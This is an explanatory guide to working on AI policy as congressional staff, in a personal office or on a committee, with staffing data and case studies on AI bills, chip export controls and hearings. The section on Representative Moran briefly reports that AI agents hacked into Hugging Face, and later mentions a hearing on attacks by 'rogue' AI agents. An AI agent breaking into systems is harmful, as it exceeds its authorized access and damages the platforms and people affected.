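# Working on AI policy in the US Congress: committee staff or personal office

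## How committees and personal offices are staffed

Congressional staff research, draft and negotiate for members of Congress, and answer their mail. Most policy staff in both the House, which has 435 voting members, and the Senate, which has 100, work for either a personal office or a committee. Personal office staff work for a single senator or representative, some in Washington and some in the home state or district. Committee staff work for a group of members, such as Senate Commerce or House Armed Services, that examines bills on particular subjects and questions the agencies responsible for those subjects. Bills on artificial intelligence need the work of both kinds of staff. For someone who wants to work on AI policy, the choice between them determines who they work for and how much of their week goes to AI.

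Congress has no central office that hires policy staff. Each member and committee sets its own structure, job descriptions and pay, according to *Positions with Members and Committees*, a U.S. House of Representatives page for job applicants. The job ladders below therefore reflect custom rather than civil service grades, and one office's "legislative assistant" may do the same work as another's "policy advisor".

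### The personal office

The most junior employee is the staff assistant, who answers the phone, greets visitors and arranges tours. The legislative correspondent, one level up, drafts replies to constituents' letters and emails and may handle a minor issue or two. A legislative assistant has sole responsibility for a larger set of issues, and reads the bills, meets the interest groups, advises the member how to vote, and develops the member's own bills and amendments on them. The legislative director manages this team and often keeps the issues that matter most to the member. The chief of staff runs the whole office.

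The member is the legal employer of personal office staff. Under the Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023, updated June 2026), each representative is an "employing authority" who sets the terms of employment and pays staff from a single annual allowance. Federal law caps a House office at 18 permanent employees, plus four more who must be interns, part-time, temporary, shared with another office or on unpaid leave. Fellows, whom an outside organization usually pays and places in an office for a limited time, are not employees and don't count toward the cap, so a representative with no vacancy can still take on an AI specialist as a fellow.

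Senators also employ their own staff, though the House cap does not apply to them. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research arm, describes each senator's office as its own hiring authority and warns that a retirement or lost election can end staff jobs abruptly. Staff have little protection at other times either. The Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Model Employee Handbook*, a template for House offices, refers to employment "at will", which means the employer can end it at any time for any lawful reason.

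Much of a personal office's work is unrelated to legislation. A report for the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) estimated that members had an average of seven employees in their district offices. Many were caseworkers, who help residents with problems such as delayed passport applications or missing veterans' benefits. The median district had about 743,000 people. Washington staff also answer constituents' mail, and a legislative assistant who covers AI normally reviews replies on every other subject in their portfolio as well.

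### The committee

Every committee has a chair, who is the senior member from the majority party, and a ranking member, who is the senior member from the minority. Each usually has a separate staff, led by a staff director. The policy staff below the director are usually called professional staff members or counsel. They do much the same work, but counsel are lawyers. Committees also have junior posts for clerks and research assistants, though fewer than personal offices do.

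Formally, the House gives committee chairs the power to hire staff, and the Speaker sets a ceiling on the number of employees, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2023). Committees then divide that power in their own rules. The House Agriculture Committee's rules for the current Congress, the 119th, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), are fairly typical. They let the chair appoint, pay and remove the majority's staff, and let the ranking member do the same for the minority's staff within an agreed budget. A minority counsel on that committee therefore answers to the ranking member, and the chair has little power over their job.

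Both rules and custom determine how committee posts are divided between the parties. One clause of House Rule X requires fair treatment of the minority in the appointment of staff paid from the committee funding resolutions. Another lets the minority select up to a third of a core group of professional staff, to a maximum of ten people. In *House Committee Funding*, Brudnick (2025) found a general consensus that the minority should get at least one-third of all committee staff. Senate Rule XXVII goes further than the House rule. It says committee staffs should reflect the relative numbers of majority and minority members, and that the minority members can claim at least a third of the money for personnel. Since Senate majorities tend to be narrow, a Senate minority generally gets a larger share of staff than a House minority. When control of the House changes, as it will in January 2027,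 the power to fill about two-thirds of its committee posts passes to the other party.

Committee staffing is partisan now, but it was not always. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 created professional committee staff and required committees to choose them for fitness alone, without regard to party (Lenhart 2026, *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*). A second act, in 1970, reserved some of the posts for the minority party.

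Committee staff do not do casework. The House Budget Committee's rules bar its staff from any duties except committee business, and the House handbooks forbid members to spend committee money on their personal offices or personal office money on committees. A person can work for two House employers at once as a "shared employee", but the two jobs remain separate.

### Five or six subjects against one

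Job advertisements give a fair idea of how wide a personal office portfolio is. In May 2026, a House vacancy bulletin (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) advertised for a "Legislative Counsel/ Policy Advisor" in the office of Representative Glenn Ivey of Maryland. Ivey wanted someone with a background in matters before the Homeland Security, Judiciary and Appropriations committees, and at least two years' experience as a legislative aide or in a similar post. Those committees deal with border security, criminal law, copyright and annual federal spending.

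Legislative assistants in personal offices cover many issues because each office has few staff. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted an average of 15 people per member's office, of whom between eight and nine worked in Washington. Without the chief of staff, the scheduler, the press secretary and the front desk, perhaps four people are left to cover everything the House votes on. A legislative assistant who handles AI might also handle telecommunications, energy, education, trade and veterans, and will set AI work aside in a week when a big veterans' bill is on the floor.

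A committee counsel who covers only technology has time to learn a statute well and get to know the officials who administer it. Those officials have reason to respond, because the committee can summon the head of their agency to a hearing and rewrite the law that governs the agency. Lenhart, a former congressional technologist and aide, credits committee staff with the most substantial technology work of 2019 to 2022: the House Judiciary antitrust subcommittee's investigation of the large platforms, and the drafting of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a comprehensive privacy bill. Lenhart is not neutral, since she is arguing for bigger committee staffs, but an assistant with five other subjects probably could not have done either.

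A committee counsel is limited to the subjects and agencies under the committee's jurisdiction. A counsel on the House Science Committee may be an expert on AI testing standards but have no formal part in a bill on chip exports, because that bill goes to a different committee. If a member cares about AI, the member's legislative assistant can work on it across the defense bill, copyright and export controls, and can usually take ideas directly to the member. But the assistant has no control over what a committee does with an idea unless the member is its chair or ranking member.

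Committees do not have many specialists either. In Petersen's count for 2023, House Science had 44 staff to cover space, energy research and federal science agencies as well as computing. A one-third share for the minority would be about 15 people, including the staff director and clerks. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, reported in 2023 that the committee's staff had shrunk by nearly 45 percent between 1994 and 2016, and that only 2 percent of all congressional staff held PhDs. In the 119th Congress, according to Brudnick, House Science asked for $18.6 million over two years and received $15.2 million, the steepest proportional cut to any House committee's request.

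### House and Senate

Senators' offices are far larger than representatives' offices. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) counted 4,162 people in them in 2022, or about 42 per senator, 25 of them in Washington. Office sizes vary widely, since a senator from California needs many more people than one from Wyoming. A legislative assistant in the Senate can therefore expect a narrower portfolio than one in the House, and an AI specialist has a better chance of spending most of the week on technology. Senators' offices also have more steps for promotion. *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in Senators' and Senate Committee Offices, FY2024* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) covers 24 job titles in senators' offices, while *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2021* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) covers 17 in representatives' offices.

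The two chambers are much closer in committee staff, with 1,194 in the Senate in 2022 and 1,170 in the House in 2023. But the Senate has 100 members and the House more than 400, so there are roughly four times as many committee staff per senator as per representative. Senators also sit on more committees than representatives, and most majority-party senators chair a committee or subcommittee. This gives a Senate personal office more ways to get involved in committee work.

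House members' offices had 6,680 staff in 2023, but a large share of personal office staff work far from the Capitol. Counting only Washington posts gives a policy applicant a better comparison. The two chambers had about 6,200 personal office posts there and about 2,360 committee posts, a ratio of less than three to one. Neither chamber publishes an official count by office. The researchers used telephone directories, which can miss people or list someone who has already left, so small differences between years mean little.

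### The cuts of 1995

House committees had 1,947 staff in 1994 and 1,258 in 1995, a fall of 35 percent. The number never recovered, and in 2023 it was 1,170, or 40 percent below the 1994 level.

Before the 1994 election, 367 Republican candidates signed the *Contract with America*, a list of promised reforms that included cutting committee staff by one-third. The Republicans won the House, and the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, made the cut in the rules package on the first day of the new Congress. Lenhart argues that this moved power from the committees to the Speaker's office, and the staff counts fit that account. House leadership offices grew from 112 people in 1994 to 188 in 2023, while members' personal offices shrank by only 8 percent.

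The size of the drop may be slightly overstated. In the same year, the directories showed almost 300 more people under the House's administrative officers, and Petersen cautions that similar work can appear under different headings in different years. Some of the missing committee staff may therefore have been listed under a different heading. But this does not explain most of the drop, which closely matches the promised cut of one third and does not reverse in later directories.

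Senate committee staff fell from 1,094 to 915 in 1995, but by 2022 the committees had more staff than before the cut. House committees still have many fewer jobs for applicants than in the early 1990s.

### Which committees, and what they control

Most of the important committees are standing committees, which continue from one Congress to the next and have a jurisdiction set by the chamber's rules. Under those rules, a new bill goes to the committee or committees with jurisdiction, a step called referral. A standing committee can then hold a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it onward.

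Subcommittees do the same kind of work on part of the committee's subject and send their recommendations to the full committee. Their independence varies. On House Agriculture, for example, a subcommittee may hold hearings but cannot open an investigation without first consulting the full committee's chair or a majority of the committee. In the House, subcommittee staff often work in practice for the full committee's chair, whereas Senate subcommittee chairs more often pick their own staff.

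The Appropriations committees are standing committees that write the annual spending bills. If another committee has authorized an agency to test AI models, the agency cannot do so until Appropriations provides the money. House Appropriations had 137 staff in 2023, more than any other House committee, and it is funded separately from other House committees.

Select committees exist for a particular purpose, and some of them cannot legislate. The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the China committee, can investigate, hold hearings and make recommendations, but it cannot mark up a bill, so its staff must persuade a standing committee to take up their proposals. It received $10.25 million for the 119th Congress, about two-thirds of what House Science received. The two intelligence committees are also select committees, but they can legislate,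 and they write an authorization bill for the intelligence agencies.

The table lists the AI-relevant committees from a May 2026 guide by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, plus Appropriations. The staff numbers are Congressional Research Service counts of each committee's entire staff, across both parties and all subjects.

| Agencies and laws | Senate committee (staff, 2022) | House committee (staff, 2023) |
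|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (consumer protection, competition) | Commerce, Science, and Transportation (71) | Energy and Commerce (88) |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology; National Science Foundation | Commerce, Science, and Transportation (71) | Science, Space, and Technology (44) |
| Department of Defense; the annual defense policy bill | Armed Services (52) | Armed Services (56) |
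| Department of Justice; copyright and patent law | Judiciary (136) | Judiciary (70) |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (export controls) | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (50) | Foreign Affairs (71) |
| Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (105) | Homeland Security (63) |
| Intelligence agencies | Select Intelligence (42) | Permanent Select Intelligence (35) |
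| Annual spending of all the above | Appropriations (131) | Appropriations (137) |

The House and Senate divide AI policy among their committees differently. Senate Commerce oversees both the Federal Trade Commission and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so one technology counsel there can work on a bill that gives duties to both agencies. In the House, the same bill would involve two committees, each with its own staff. Export controls on AI chips fall under the Banking Committee in the Senate and Foreign Affairs in the House, so an applicant who cares mainly about chips could easily apply to the wrong committee.

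## How each kind of staffer shapes AI legislation

Any representative or senator can introduce an AI bill, and most of these bills lapse without a vote when the two-year Congress ends. The table covers the stages of a bill from the first idea to the final text.

| Step | Personal office staffer | Committee staffer | Who can stop the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Brings the member a problem, often from a constituent, researcher or company | Finds a gap in the law while overseeing an agency | The member or chair, by declining it |
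| Drafting | Sends instructions to the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel and checks the text | Does the same for the chair or ranking member, and comments on other members' drafts | The member or chair, by dropping it |
| Cosponsors | Asks other offices to sign on | Recruits for bills that the chair or ranking member wants to move | Nobody, but a lack of cosponsors gives a chair a reason to ignore it |
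| Referral | Words the bill so that it goes to a friendly committee | Defends the committee's claim to the subject | Nobody directly, but referral decides which chair controls it |
| Markup | Briefs a member who sits on the committee and prepares amendments | Writes the text for the meeting (majority) or the alternatives to it (minority) | The chair, by never scheduling it, or a majority of the committee |
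| Floor | Advises the member how to vote and files amendments | Negotiates which amendments go into an agreed package | The majority's leaders; in the Senate, also 41 senators |
| Final negotiation | Lobbies the negotiators, unless the member is one | Writes the compromise with counterparts in the other chamber | The negotiators, either chamber or the president |

The Offices of the Legislative Counsel employ nonpartisan lawyers who turn a staffer's instructions into statutory language, so a legislative assistant can produce a usable bill without legal training. The assistant has to specify which companies the bill covers, which agency enforces it and what the penalties are. An AI specialist can do this about as well in a personal office as on a committee.

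Once a bill is referred to a committee, the chair has most of the power over it. A chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the agenda without having to argue against it. In the House, 218 members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, but few petitions succeed. The committee's majority staff advise the chair on which bills deserve a markup and usually write the revised version that members vote on. They therefore influence many AI bills they didn't start.

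Senate personal offices have a source of power on the floor that House personal offices lack. The Senate does most of its routine business by unanimous consent, so a single senator can slow almost anything by objecting, and a legislative assistant may be the one who spots the problem and recommends the objection. In the House, majority leaders decide what reaches the floor, and the Rules Committee usually decides which amendments members may offer.

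### The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted for it, said about two weeks later that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. Her vote alone could have changed the result. The ban took up about two pages of a bill of more than a thousand, and finding a clause like that is ordinary work for a personal office.

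Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Senators can use its rules to remove provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, and a plain ban on state AI laws would probably have been vulnerable. The Senate Commerce majority therefore wrote a version that made a pause on those laws a condition of federal broadband money. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, released it on June 5. The Senate parliamentarian, the nonpartisan official who advises on the rules, raised concerns, and Cruz then narrowed the condition to $500 million of new funding. Bills don't name the staff who draft them, so the text doesn't show which of Cruz's aides wrote the provision. Senate Republicans skipped committee markups on the package, so Commerce Democrats couldn't amend the provision in committee.

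Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, worried about how the provision would affect a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' likenesses. She abandoned the deal the next day and offered an amendment to strike the whole provision. She was joined by Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's ranking member; Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat; and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican.

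The amendment needed a simple majority. Democrats and the independents who sit with them had 47 votes, so four Republicans would be enough. Blackburn and Collins were two of them, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had already said he would work to remove the ban. Facing likely defeat, Cruz and the ban's other supporters voted to strike it too. At about four in the morning on July 1, the Senate removed the ban 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

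Fewer senators opposed the idea than the margin suggests. Cruz had been defending the ban days earlier, and he kept looking for ways to override state AI laws afterward. Committee staff had the advantage for most of June, because the majority side could write the provision and rewrite it for the parliamentarian. But the ban fell when one member, Blackburn, changed her mind. That last weekend, an aide in her personal office who understood the Tennessee law probably had more influence than most committee counsel.

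A shorter ban came back in the House the next year. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft that combined a three-year ban on new state AI rules with twice-yearly outside safety audits for large developers. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a technology industry nonprofit had just flown a dozen aides to Austin to meet companies lobbying on such rules, and that it had invited both committee counsel and personal office legislative directors.

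In the Senate, Cruz, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Majority Leader John Thune discussed a bill that would give AI developers a duty to take reasonable steps against harm. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By late September 2026 the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any markup would have to wait until after the November election. Cantwell has since published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, so the committee's chair and ranking member are working from different texts.

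### A chip-export bill and the annual defense bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach other measures to it. In a personal office, the military legislative assistant usually handles this. Before markup, the assistant sends the member's requests to the Armed Services Committee, whose professional staff recommend which ones to put in the draft and how to word them.

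The House drafts its version of the NDAA in parts. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists seven subcommittee drafts for fiscal year 2027, including one from the subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation. The full committee then amends a chairman's draft, and members can propose further amendments on the floor. An office that misses one stage can try again at the next, though it has to persuade more people each time.

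The Senate committee's chair, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, said in *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA* (2026) that the 2027 bill contained over 1,100 ideas, including some from every senator. With so many requests to handle, the committee's staff of about 50 can easily drop one that arrives late or is badly drafted.

The committee's own text included AI provisions that Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts had backed. One requires the Pentagon to use a competitive process when it buys AI hardware and cloud services, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. Another puts reporting requirements on the defense agency that helps review licenses to sell AI chips to China. Both concern the Defense Department, so they fall within the committee's jurisdiction.

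Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wanted a much larger change. His AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern" for a fixed period, and would let Congress block licenses for some less advanced ones. Banks introduced it on April 30, 2026 with three Democrats, including Warren, and two Republicans as cosponsors, according to his office's *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Because it dealt with export controls, the bill went to Senate Banking rather than Armed Services, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50.

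Banks and Warren therefore pushed to add it to the NDAA through the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators managing a bill put together for the floor. *Tech* (2026), a July 15 news story reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reports that the package would include the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills, and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved a version of each. Of the related bills, the MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would make businesses track AI chips abroad. By then the ban on chip sales had shrunk from two years to 18 months.

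*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a July 14 press release from Banks's office, announced that he had secured the act's inclusion in the defense bill. The act was part of a proposed amendment to that bill. On the same day, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost. Wicker complained in his statement that the vote held up 86 further amendments, including bipartisan provisions on chips and AI.

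The House advanced its own version in July. The Senate never passed its own version of several recent NDAAs, including the 2022, 2023 and 2025 bills, and the leaders of the two Armed Services committees negotiated the final text informally. Committee staff do even more of the drafting in those years, because most senators get no chance to amend the bill on the floor.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the three chip bills in the final package. The last approval they needed came on December 3 from Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Banking Committee's chair. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott had not signaled support before. The negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have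 barred foreign companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the new version would require them to get US permission.

IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that on December 7 the chip ban was still not law and Banks was urging the Senate to pass it in the defense bill without delay. He had reason to worry that negotiators would drop it. In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for its 2026 NDAA, which included his GAIN AI Act, a measure to put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of Chinese ones. Faisal writes that Nvidia then lobbied against the measure with White House backing, and that the negotiators dropped it.

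From his personal office, Banks could start the bill and find cosponsors, but he couldn't get it into the final text without the agreement of several committee leaders. Armed Services staff manage the draft, but by custom they add a provision on another committee's subject only if that committee's leaders agree. For an applicant who cares about chip exports, a job on Senate Banking may be at least as useful as one on Armed Services.

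### An AI bill from outside the main committees

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sits on Ways and Means (which writes tax law), Ethics and the China committee. None of these committees is likely to mark up a major AI bill. But at the end of June 2026 Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require companies that develop the most advanced AI systems to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches.

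About a month later, OpenAI revealed that AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* (Irwin, 2026), Moran's bill was the only one that would have forced OpenAI to be open about the attack. A personal office can do this kind of work quickly because it needs only the member's approval to introduce a bill. Committee staff usually have to fit such work into the chair's agenda.

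Moran's office has also used other members' bills. In July he cosponsored the Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow their models, and he has cosponsored three export control bills that could go into the NDAA. Cosponsoring takes little work. It doesn't give Moran control of a bill, but it gives his staff a reason to talk to the lead sponsor's staff about the wording and shows a committee chair that the bill has Republican support.

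Moran is now hiring an AI fellow for the 120th Congress, in addition to the legislative staffer who already handles AI. According to Irwin, this appears to be the only case of a House member directly recruiting someone to work solely on AI in a personal office. Committee staff normally provide technical knowledge through briefings for their members, which personal staff then adapt to each member's priorities. The committees with the most AI expertise don't prepare such briefings for Moran, so the fellow would provide some of the missing knowledge.

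The fellow will also start at an awkward time, because Moran's bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first, and he will then be in the House minority. If the office reintroduces the bill, it will need Democratic support to get a markup. Moran has said he is looking at a proposal from Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia that uses parts of the incident reporting and kill switch bills. A fellow in Moran's office could spend weeks working out that text with Democratic staff, but the chair of the committee that receives the bill could still ignore it.

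### Studies of staff and lawmaking

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) studied House members' staff from 1994 to 2013. It found that members advanced more legislation, and more significant legislation, when they kept more experienced legislative staff. The benefit went mostly to committee chairs and the most junior members. The researchers argue that chairs have powers that experienced staff know how to use, while new members lack the experience that such staff can supply.

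This finding is somewhat encouraging for an experienced legislative assistant considering a first-term member's office. It applies less to an AI researcher who has never worked in Congress, because the study measured experience, not technical knowledge. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a research group, quotes the same researchers as suggesting that experienced staff help by dealing with interest groups, negotiating details and knowing House procedure. An AI expert would have to learn most of that on the job.

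The study compares members according to the staff they retain, so its findings apply more to personal offices than to committees. They can't be used to determine whether the same person would achieve more as a legislative assistant or as a professional staff member. The link between experience and success also isn't proof that one causes the other, because effective members may attract better staff and keep them longer.

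A sudden loss of staff gives better evidence of whether staff make lawmakers more effective. In 1995 the House stopped legislative service organizations, groups of members who shared research staff, from using official House resources. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes research showing that the groups' leaders became less effective after they lost those staff. Individual members hadn't chosen the change, so the result is harder to explain by good lawmakers hiring good people. But one of the main groups was the Democratic Study Group, and Democrats lost their House majority the same year. The researchers adjusted for members' party standing and positions of influence, and the finding depends on how well those adjustments worked.

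The measure such studies usually use is also a problem. Volden and Wiseman, two of the researchers on the 2018 study, developed the standard score of legislative effectiveness, which originally tracked the bills each member sponsored. If the chip ban becomes law inside the NDAA, Banks would get little credit under a score of that kind, and the Armed Services and Banking staff who settled the wording would get none.

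## What each kind of staffer can do in hearings and oversight

Congress can pressure AI companies and federal agencies without passing a bill. Committees hold hearings, request documents and publish what they find, and individual members write letters. Majority committee staff have the most control over this work because they serve the chair, who decides what the committee looks into. Personal office staff do more in hearings than in investigations, since they write many of the questions members ask.

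### How staff prepare a hearing

A Senate hearing usually begins with a memo to the chair. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a checklist for staff, the memo covers why the committee needs the hearing, who might testify, what should come of it, and the political considerations. Majority staff normally write this memo, though the checklist doesn't assign every task to one group of staff. Minority staff and other members' legislative assistants can suggest a subject, but they can't schedule a hearing on it. Even majority staff have to interest the chair first, and *Do's and Don'ts of an Oversight Hearing*, a guide from the Washington watchdog group POGO, advises staff to "get them outraged!"

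Majority staff also pick most of the witnesses, sounding people out informally before the chair sends formal invitations. POGO recommends interviewing witnesses beforehand, so that staff can write better questions and no answer surprises the member. It also suggests putting a whistleblower on the first panel, so that the executives on the second have to respond to the allegations.

Minority staff can bring in witnesses too. Senate rules entitle the minority to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, except in the Appropriations Committee. In the House, a majority of the committee's minority members must request witnesses in writing before the hearing ends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). The two staffs usually agree on the witness list informally. At a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2025, the Republicans'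 three witnesses wanted federal law to override state AI rules, and the Democrats' witnesses defended state safeguards, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025).

Several days before the hearing, committee staff send members a briefing memo. They also put together briefing books with the testimony, background on the witnesses and suggested questions. Minority staff generally prepare separate material for minority members.

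Each member's personal staff then decide what to use. Members often get only about five minutes each with the witnesses, so a legislative assistant may have to choose three or four questions. POGO advises writing the expected answer after each question, along with enough facts to press a difficult witness. Someone who knows how AI companies test their models will find this much easier than a generalist. A member who isn't on the committee can't ask questions, but their staff can pass some to a friendly member's office.

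Members can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing, known as questions for the record. Committee staff may draft some of these and summarize the testimony, according to a Congressional Research Service (2010) guide. Personal office staff can write others for their own members. Written questions suit a staffer with technical expertise, because the member doesn't have to argue the details in person. But the answers arrive after most reporters have stopped covering the hearing, and a witness who answers vaguely faces no immediate follow-up.

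### The Senate's privacy and technology subcommittee

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law has held some of Congress's best-known AI hearings. Marsha Blackburn chairs it and Amy Klobuchar is the ranking member. The official record of its July 2025 hearing on data privacy, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protecting the Virtual You* (2026), lists a chief counsel for each party but not who hired them. Judiciary subcommittee leaders choose their own counsel, as is common in the Senate, and those counsel often handle the senator's other Judiciary business too. These committee jobs are closer to a personal office than jobs with the full committee's chair are.

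At the July hearing, Blackburn promoted two of her bills, on children's online safety and app stores, in her opening statement. Klobuchar talked about a privacy bill she had backed in 2019. Only one other senator, Adam Schiff of California, is listed as present. A counsel preparing a hearing like this writes mainly for one senator and needs to know that senator's bills, including those that went to other committees.

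Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired the subcommittee's most famous AI hearing on May 16, 2023, with Josh Hawley as the ranking member. Blumenthal opened by playing an AI clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had drafted, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Overview of the first U.S. Senate hearing on the “Oversight of A.I.”* (2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged the senators to regulate AI. Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed a framework that included licensing for sophisticated AI systems.

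Outside groups also sent material for the record. One report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, takes up more than 1,200 pages of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). Staff can get a document into the record fairly easily, but senators may not read it.

Altman testified to Senate Commerce in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies release AI systems would be "disastrous". R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from a think tank that favors light regulation, links the change partly to the Trump administration's friendlier policy. Cruz had also called the hearing for a different purpose, to find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain".

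### From a chatbot hearing to the GUARD Act

In the current Congress, Hawley chairs a different Senate Judiciary subcommittee, on Crime and Counterterrorism, and has used it for several AI hearings. One, *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2025), dealt with AI companies' use of copyrighted works. Another, *Your Data, Their Profit* (2026), covered companies that use AI and personal data to set prices.

The subcommittee's September 2025 hearing was about the harm chatbots can do to children. At the hearing, Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, warned about sexual content, mental health risks and a false sense of human connection, according to the Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt discusses dangers of AI chatbots in Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2025).

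The next month, Hawley, Blumenthal, Britt, Mark Warner of Virginia and Chris Murphy of Connecticut introduced the GUARD Act. *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), from Warner's office, names all five. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves.

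The full Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, as parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office. Congress has not yet enacted the bill.

Hawley's subcommittee staff could help the bill by organizing a hearing on the problem just before he introduced it. Warner and Murphy don't sit on Judiciary, so their personal staff could work on the text, but neither senator could vote at the markup. Hawley's hearing probably helped, but it's hard to tell how much, because parents had already sued chatbot companies and the senators might have introduced the bill anyway.

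Hawley took the subject of AI with him to a different subcommittee from the one he had helped lead in 2023. On September 30, 2026, he chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents, held by a Homeland Security subcommittee that covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). He used it to pitch a bill that would make technology companies liable for such attacks (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

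Blackburn's subcommittee has kept working on technology, but on her priorities. It held a hearing on AI deepfakes in May 2025 and heard from former Meta researchers about child safety late that year. In May 2026 it took up court verdicts on social media (Senate Judiciary Committee, *From the Courtroom to Congress*, 2026). In June 2026 the full committee approved the NO FAKES Act, a bill Blackburn cosponsors that would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized AI copies, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026).

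The Senate Judiciary Committee has also worked on issues other than AI and online safety. Its 2026 hearing *Arctic Frost Accountability* was about how phone companies responded to Jack Smith, the special counsel who investigated Trump. A counsel hired for AI expertise could have spent weeks on that hearing.

Applicants should check a senator's record on AI before considering the subcommittee's name. They should also expect new chairs in January, when Democrats take over the Senate majority (Hickok and Rotenberg, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, 2026).

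### Letters, subpoenas and GAO requests

Any member can write to an AI company and ask how it tests its models. A legislative assistant can draft the letter in a day, and the company can ignore it. Committee staff have stronger tools, though the minority's are more limited.

| Tool | Majority committee staff | Minority committee staff | Personal office staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Write for the chair, who may be able to follow up with a subpoena | Write for the ranking member, who usually can't | Write for any member, with no power to compel an answer |
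| Subpoena | Prepare it for the chair or committee to issue | Advise the ranking member, whose consent most Senate chairs need | No authority |
| Deposition (private questioning under oath) | Question the witness, if the committee has the authority | In the House, get equal time to question | No authority |
| Government Accountability Office study | Request it for the chair, or write it into a committee report | Request it for the ranking member, with the same priority as the chair's | Request it for the member, with lower priority |

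Committees rely mostly on informal contacts and voluntary requests, which the *Congressional Oversight Manual* calls the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. POGO tells staff to use a subpoena only as a last resort. But the possibility of a subpoena gives a company a reason to answer a committee's letter before one from an ordinary member.

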